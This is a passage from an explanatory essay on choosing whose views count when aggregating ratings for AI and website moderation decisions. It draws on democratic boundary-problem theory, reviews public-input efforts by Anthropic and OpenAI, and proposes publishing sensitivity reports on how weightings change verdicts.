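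Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision can be democratic without being "democratic all the way down". They imagine a monarch who introduces fair voting rules just before handing over power. The people's later votes are democratic even though no one voted on the rules. If every rule needed an earlier vote, no decision in history would count as democratic, but most people believe some decisions have been democratic.

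The reply refutes the claim that a starting point nobody voted on spoils everything after it, but it gives the operators no basis for choosing one. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think the choice depends on what makes democracy valuable, and that people with different views of its value will define the group differently. Arrhenius similarly distinguishes democracy as an ideal from voting as a practical way to approximate it. The operators can judge a weighting by how well it serves an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, without first holding a vote on it.

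Goodin prefers the all-affected principle as an ideal. But whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, so he concluded that a consistent version would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Applied to the website, the principle makes everyone alive the target, and the ratings don't determine a verdict for that target.

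The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people the rules bind, here roughly the site's members. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

Agreement can also end the regress in practice. Members of A and B may disagree about the comment and still all accept a rule of one vote per member. Baum notes that aggregation is irrelevant wherever people agree, so the weights in a vote on that rule would make no difference, just as they make none for the threat of violence.

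### Reaching a verdict without agreeing on exact weights

People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on a range. If both groups accept that B's share should be between 40% and 60%, the original comment is labeled "harmful" throughout that range, so they don't need to settle the exact figure. If the range starts at 20%, it includes the break-even share, and the dispute remains.

The operators could also protect minorities directly with a rule that removes any comment that at least two-thirds of either group call harmful. The original comment would then come down under any weights, since every B rater objected. The political insult and the joke about A's religion would also come down, though most of the other group sees no harm in them. Of the six comments in the table, this rule removes four, while equal weights remove three. Protecting people from harmful comments therefore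 restricts what others can post, and the operators have to choose the two-thirds threshold.

The operators also have to choose the groups. Baum compares this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. If the operators give every group an equal say and then split A into younger and older members with the same opinions, B's share falls from one half to one third, and the verdict becomes a tie although nobody has changed their mind.

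Publishing the groups and weights in advance, like a jury's composition, makes such moves easier to detect, especially if people have a way to object. But raters who know the rules can exploit them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. With the website's weights, if a B rater did this alongside two A raters, the weighted average would fall from 4 to 2. Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a weighted median would equal the B rater's score, because that rater has two-thirds of the weight.

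People can also manipulate who is in the population. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers extreme cases such as fertility policy and genocide. On a website, a group could sign up thousands of sympathetic members before the operators count the membership. Counting only people who had joined by an earlier date would prevent this.

Some decisions don't need a common verdict. Conitzer and colleagues compare AI users to diners who disagree about restaurants and split up instead of making the minority go along. On the website, each member could similarly choose one of the separate filters mentioned earlier. But many people never change their settings, so the operators would still choose for them by setting the default. A personal filter also can't protect someone whose home address appears in a comment, because the danger comes from other people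 reading it.

### How developers have chosen whose input counts

When AI companies consult the public, they usually decide themselves whose views count. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained a language model on principles from the public, in a process that begins with identifying a target population. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications to its grant programme for experiments in democratic input to AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winning teams.

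OpenAI introduced its 2025 consultation of about 1,000 people by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It found that participants largely agreed with its Model Spec. However, the company also wrote the questions. In a follow-up on its alignment blog, OpenAI says it used synthetic prompts based on scenarios that covered the Model Spec's principles. High agreement on such prompts is encouraging, but it can't show what people would have wanted on matters the Model Spec leaves out.

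Participants also rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. They could add their own criteria, but no other participant saw these, so only its author rated each added criterion, while many people could rate each one on OpenAI's list. This is also a form of weighting, and adjusting for the participants' demographics would not correct it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

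Several proposals from 2026 would take the choice away from companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. The two proposals would represent different populations. An assembly that mirrors humanity would have few members from a small community, even when a decision mainly concerned that community.

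Even with independence, the organisers of an assembly would have to decide which traits it should match, but independence would change who can hold them to account. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials currently make the important decisions, and argues that any replacement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Weighting can help with representativeness, but transparency and accountability depend on whether outsiders can inspect the weights and get them changed.

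### Publishing a sensitivity report

Operators can show outsiders how much the weights matter by publishing a sensitivity report that lists the verdicts under several defensible weightings, the break-even share for each disputed item, and the number of verdicts that change. Suppose the website tests 1,000 comments and gets these results.

| Weighting | Group B's share | Comments judged harmful | Verdicts that differ from the members' |
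|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool as recruited | 0.20 | 186 | 50 |
| Residents of the home country | 0.30 | 192 | 32 |
| Members of the site | 0.50 | 200 | 0 |
| Members, with B counted double | 0.67 | 210 | 20 |

The correction changes 50 verdicts between the first and third rows, or 5% of all the comments. Of these, 32 become "harmful" and 18 become "not harmful", so the net rise of 14 harmful comments understates the effect. If the groups have opposite majority verdicts on 120 comments, the correction changes 42% of the verdicts that weights could affect.

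The report should also give a margin of error for each break-even share. Without it, readers could mistake a shortage of B raters for a disagreement about values. The operators can fix a shortage by recruiting more of them, but a dispute about the target needs a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

An operator could still mislead readers by listing only weightings that give the same verdict. Publishing the break-even share makes this harder, because readers can compare it with the weight they think group B deserves. With three or more groups, there is no single break-even share, since the weight that one group loses could go to any of the others. In that case, the operator should publish the share of each group that called the comment harmful, so that anyone can calculate the verdict with different weights.
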